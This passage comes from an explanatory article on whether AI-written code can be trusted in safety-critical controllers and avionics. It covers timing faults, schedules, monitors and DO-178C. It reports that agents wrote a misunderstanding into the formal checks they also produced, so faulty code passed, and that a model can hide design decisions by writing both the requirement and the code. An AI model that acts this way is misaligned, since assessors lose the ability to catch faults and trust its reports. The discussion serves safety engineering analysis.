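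When the researchers doubled the time allowed for the whole task, only 45 of the 2,429 runs that had missed a deadline succeeded, so most of these programs were not just slow. Many of the other programs may have been waiting for something that would never happen, but the records do not establish the cause.

Kim and colleagues adapted four systems that generate and verify controller code, and none consistently outperformed GPT-5.5 alone. In one of them, Agents4PLC, the programs for 11 tasks passed all their formal checks. These programs completed 37 of 40 runs and broke no safety rules, but the tasks may have been easier ones.

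All three failures came from one program. It had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor would then confirm that the receiver had it. The program instead waited for the confirmation before opening the gripper, so it waited forever. The agents had written the same misunderstanding into the formal checks, so the program passed them.

The researchers' own programs all passed, but the researchers had used them to validate the benchmark, so they are not a fair human baseline. The simulated equipment may also respond differently from real equipment. Comparable trials with flight or medical software are hard to find.

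### Designs with fewer interleavings

Engineers can avoid many timing faults by choosing a design in which the harmful interleavings cannot happen. The simplest is a fixed schedule. Suppose that an aircraft computer must calculate control movements every 20 milliseconds, and update the navigation and the display every 40:

| Time slot | Tasks, in order | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 ms | control (6 ms), navigation (9 ms) | 15 ms |
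| 20 to 40 ms | control (6 ms), display (8 ms) | 14 ms |

The computer repeats this pattern for as long as it runs. Each task finishes before the next one starts, so there is only one order to test. If the computer also copies all its inputs at the start of each slot, the fault in the thrust reverser program cannot occur.

The engineers must know the longest time each task can take. If a model's unnecessary checks lengthened the navigation task by 6 milliseconds, the first slot would overrun. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argues that engineers should choose a predictable processor and prove a time limit rather than choose an unpredictable one and estimate the limit statistically. His company sells tools for such proofs, but the advice follows from the design. The advice is harder to apply to processors with several cores, because one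 core can delay another's access to memory.

A fixed schedule controls only the computer's timing. Industrial controllers already read inputs, calculate and set outputs in a regular cycle, and the program with the slow gripper still failed. The machine moves at its own speed, so the program has to check what has actually happened.

When a system needs several threads, its designers can restrict what those threads may do. The Ravenscar profile, a set of limits on the programming language Ada, fixes the number of threads in advance and allows only simple forms of waiting. On a single processor, its locking rules also prevent deadlocks caused by threads waiting for each other's locks. The compiler can enforce many of these limits, whether a person or a machine wrote the code. But it will still accept deposit code that releases its lock too early, which could make Anna's £30 disappear.

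Partitioning separates programs that run on the same computer. The operating system gives each program its own memory and share of processor time, so a cabin display program that runs too long cannot take time from the flight controls. A company could therefore use machine-written code in the less critical partitions first. The partitions still exchange some data, and their messages can still be in the wrong order.

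An independent monitor is a simple second system that can stop the main one, like the safety circuits of the Therac-20. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how such a design can support a strong claim. Suppose that the main system fails on one in 10,000 occasions, and that an assessor sees a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor contains any dangerous fault at all. The chance that both fail on the same occasion is then at most:

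`1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000`

The calculation allows for the worst case, in which a faulty monitor fails every time the main system does, so it does not assume that the two systems fail on different inputs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the design leads to a formula an engineer can work out with simple arithmetic. A team would need 30 million failure-free tests to support the final figure directly, but only 30,000 to support the main system's share of it.

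The one in 1,000 is hard to justify. A monitor has to be simple enough for people to understand it completely or prove it correct. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no real problem was yet small and well understood enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. The assessor could also be wrong about both systems for the same reason, such as a mistaken requirement. A monitor also needs a safe action to take, such as shutting down a reactor, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

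When a model writes the code, a monitor lets people concentrate their effort on a small program. The model might write a large, changeable main system while experienced engineers write the monitor from separately checked requirements. If the same agent writes both, it may repeat the mistake about the receiver's sensor in each.

### What regulators have said

Aviation regulators have published plans for AI, but these mostly concern AI systems that operate in aviation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explained in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that such systems raise problems that conventional software does not. Their performance depends on training data, and engineers may struggle to derive their behaviour from requirements. Ordinary code written by a model is different because it stays the same once written, and people can read and test it.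 EASA's argument applies more directly to the model used as a tool to write that code.

EASA also published a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August 2026. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency plans to develop methods for assuring the safety of AI. Neither the draft nor the roadmap removes the need to show that ordinary flight software meets its requirements.

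Companies may be able to propose an alternative to DO-178C, which is an accepted way to satisfy the regulators but not the only possible one. In June 2019, EASA and FAA officials and industry representatives began working out how to assess alternatives, and their June 2021 report set out criteria for accepting other standards. An alternative for machine-written code would presumably have to give at least as much confidence as DO-178C. Official statements that deal directly with machine-written code are harder to find for cars, medical devices and industrial controllers.

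### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Some engineers could reasonably argue that the existing standards are enough. An assessor can judge the evidence they need, which consists of requirements, traceability links, reviews and test results, without knowing who wrote the code. Human authors cannot always explain their code either. If a machine-written function has a clear requirement and passes the same independent checks, there seems little reason to treat it differently. Agents could even improve the evidence by drafting links and tests that people find tedious to write.

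The opposing argument is that the process depends on what the people or tools writing the code disclose. Suppose a program must ignore faulty speed readings, but the requirement doesn't specify what to use instead. A programmer decides to keep the last good reading for two seconds. Under DO-178C, this decision becomes a derived requirement because it goes beyond the original requirements. The developers have to record it, justify it and report it to the engineers who assess safety, who may know that two seconds is too long during landing.

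A model can make the same decision without anyone noticing. Coverage analysis may expose it if the decision adds a branch that no test reaches, and a reviewer may ask where the two seconds came from. But if the model writes both the detailed requirement and the code, the two will match and the number will look official. People can hide decisions this way too. A company could require its agents to list every decision, but it would then need to check how many the lists leave out.

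The existing standards seem to work best for sequential code with precise requirements, where independent tests can expose a mistake without the author's help. They offer less protection against timing faults, because MC/DC does not measure interleavings and reviewers have to know which steps must run as a unit. A manufacturer could put human and machine code for the same requirements through its full process, then count the timing faults the process missed in each.
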